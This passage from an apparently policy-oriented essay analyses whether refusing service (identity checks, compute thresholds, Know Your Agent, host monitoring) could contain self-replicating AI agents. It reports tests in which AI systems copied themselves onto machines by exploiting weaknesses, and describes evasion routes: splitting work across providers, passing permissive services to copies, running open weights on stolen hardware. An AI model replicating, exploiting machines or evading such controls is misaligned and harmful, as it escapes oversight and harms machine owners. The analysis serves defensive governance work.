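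The comparison with computer viruses is more informative, though it gives reasons for both reassurance and concern. An ordinary worm runs on almost any computer and costs nothing to run, while an agent needs GPUs or a hosted model, which makes it easier to stop by cutting off its computing power. But a worm follows a fixed program, and an agent can look for another way into a machine or try to earn money when a theft fails. The record of worms is good evidence that defenders can live with self-copying software, but weaker evidence that they could contain software that adapts.

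Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that the threat is near. They cite experiments in which AI systems replicated without an explicit instruction, and Palisade's test, in which AI systems copied themselves onto machines by exploiting weaknesses. Palisade's test is better evidence of technical skill than of an ability to maintain a population without human help.

Müller and colleagues also argue for precaution because waiting for certainty could be disastrous. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, objects that precaution has downsides too, and that current AI systems have no drives. But software can copy itself without drives, as computer worms do, and a person can tell an agent to replicate. Boudry accepts that self-replicating AI might one day get loose and supports a ban on releasing it, so the two sides disagree mainly about how near the danger is and how bad it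 would be.

### What refusing service could achieve

Several proposals would make it harder for unknown customers to obtain models or computing power. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, suggests that developers could check users' identities before giving them access to models with dangerous capabilities, much as banks check their customers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that cloud companies verify anyone who uses more than a set amount of computing power and refuse service to those who fail the check.

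That kind of threshold is meant for large-scale computing, so it could miss replicating agents, whose copies could each run on one or two GPUs and stay far below it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also warns that a customer refused by one company can divide its work among several companies or countries. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) would have providers add up each customer's use and report it to the US government twice a year, and says they would probably need to share information to catch customers who split their work. These reports might reveal a large population of agents after it had grown, but they would be much too slow to stop agents that copy themselves within hours.

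For agents that handle money, *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes a check called Know Your Agent. A company would find out who operates an agent, which legal person is responsible for it, how much it may spend and how to revoke its authority. This check suits agents better than a limit on computing power does. It would still accept Alice's agent, because Alice is a real customer with a valid account, but the company would then have somebody to contact and a way to stop the spending.

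*Personality Self-Replicators* suggests that hosts monitor for servers that send frequent requests to model companies, and that those companies learn to recognize replicating agents. But legitimate agents also send frequent requests, so hosts could flag them by mistake. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) notes the objection that identity checks conflict with privacy rules, and raises doubts about whether dangerous uses would always stand out from normal computing patterns.

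Checks that miss some agents can still stop a population from growing when each agent needs several services. Suppose an agent needs a model, a server and a payment service, with five companies offering each, and every company independently refuses 90% of replicating agents. The agent has a 41% chance of finding at least one willing company for each service, but only a 7% chance of finding all three. If it would otherwise have left ten working copies, it now leaves an average of 0.7, so the population shrinks.

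An agent that finds three willing companies can pass their names to its copies, which then no longer face the 7% odds. After that, the checks protect people only if somebody finds and closes the permissive services. A single company that accepts everyone, as Conway Cloud is meant to, can matter more than how strict the others are on average.

Removing copies after they start can also help. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a one-quarter increase in the share of agents lost would raise the critical group size from about 463 to about 2,900. The benefit depends heavily on how much cooperation helps the agents. If cooperation had ten times the effect, the same increase in losses would raise the critical group size only from 22 to 27.

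In passages that Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues argue that any control short of 100% favours the systems best able to evade it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. The risk is real, particularly for agents that can redesign themselves. But imperfect control can still end a population, as when people eradicated smallpox without vaccinating everyone. It has to keep each copy from leaving more than one successor on average, and the population has to die out before any line of copies finds a way around it.

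Whether refusal still works once a service is widespread depends on the service. Once spores of the pines' fungi had accumulated in the soil, nobody could easily remove them. Published weights and agent programs are similar, since a company cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. A server, however, needs power, repairs and monthly payment, and its owner can refuse an agent it accepted last year, even if thousands of other companies rent out similar machines.

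Widespread hosting is hard to cut off because many owners would have to act, and each loses money by turning customers away. Hijacked machines are even harder to cut off because their owners may not know they are supplying anything. Refusing service is therefore likely to work best against agents that rely on hosted models, while few companies sell models good enough for the job. It will work less well against agents that have their own copies of open-weight models and can run them on cheap or stolen hardware.
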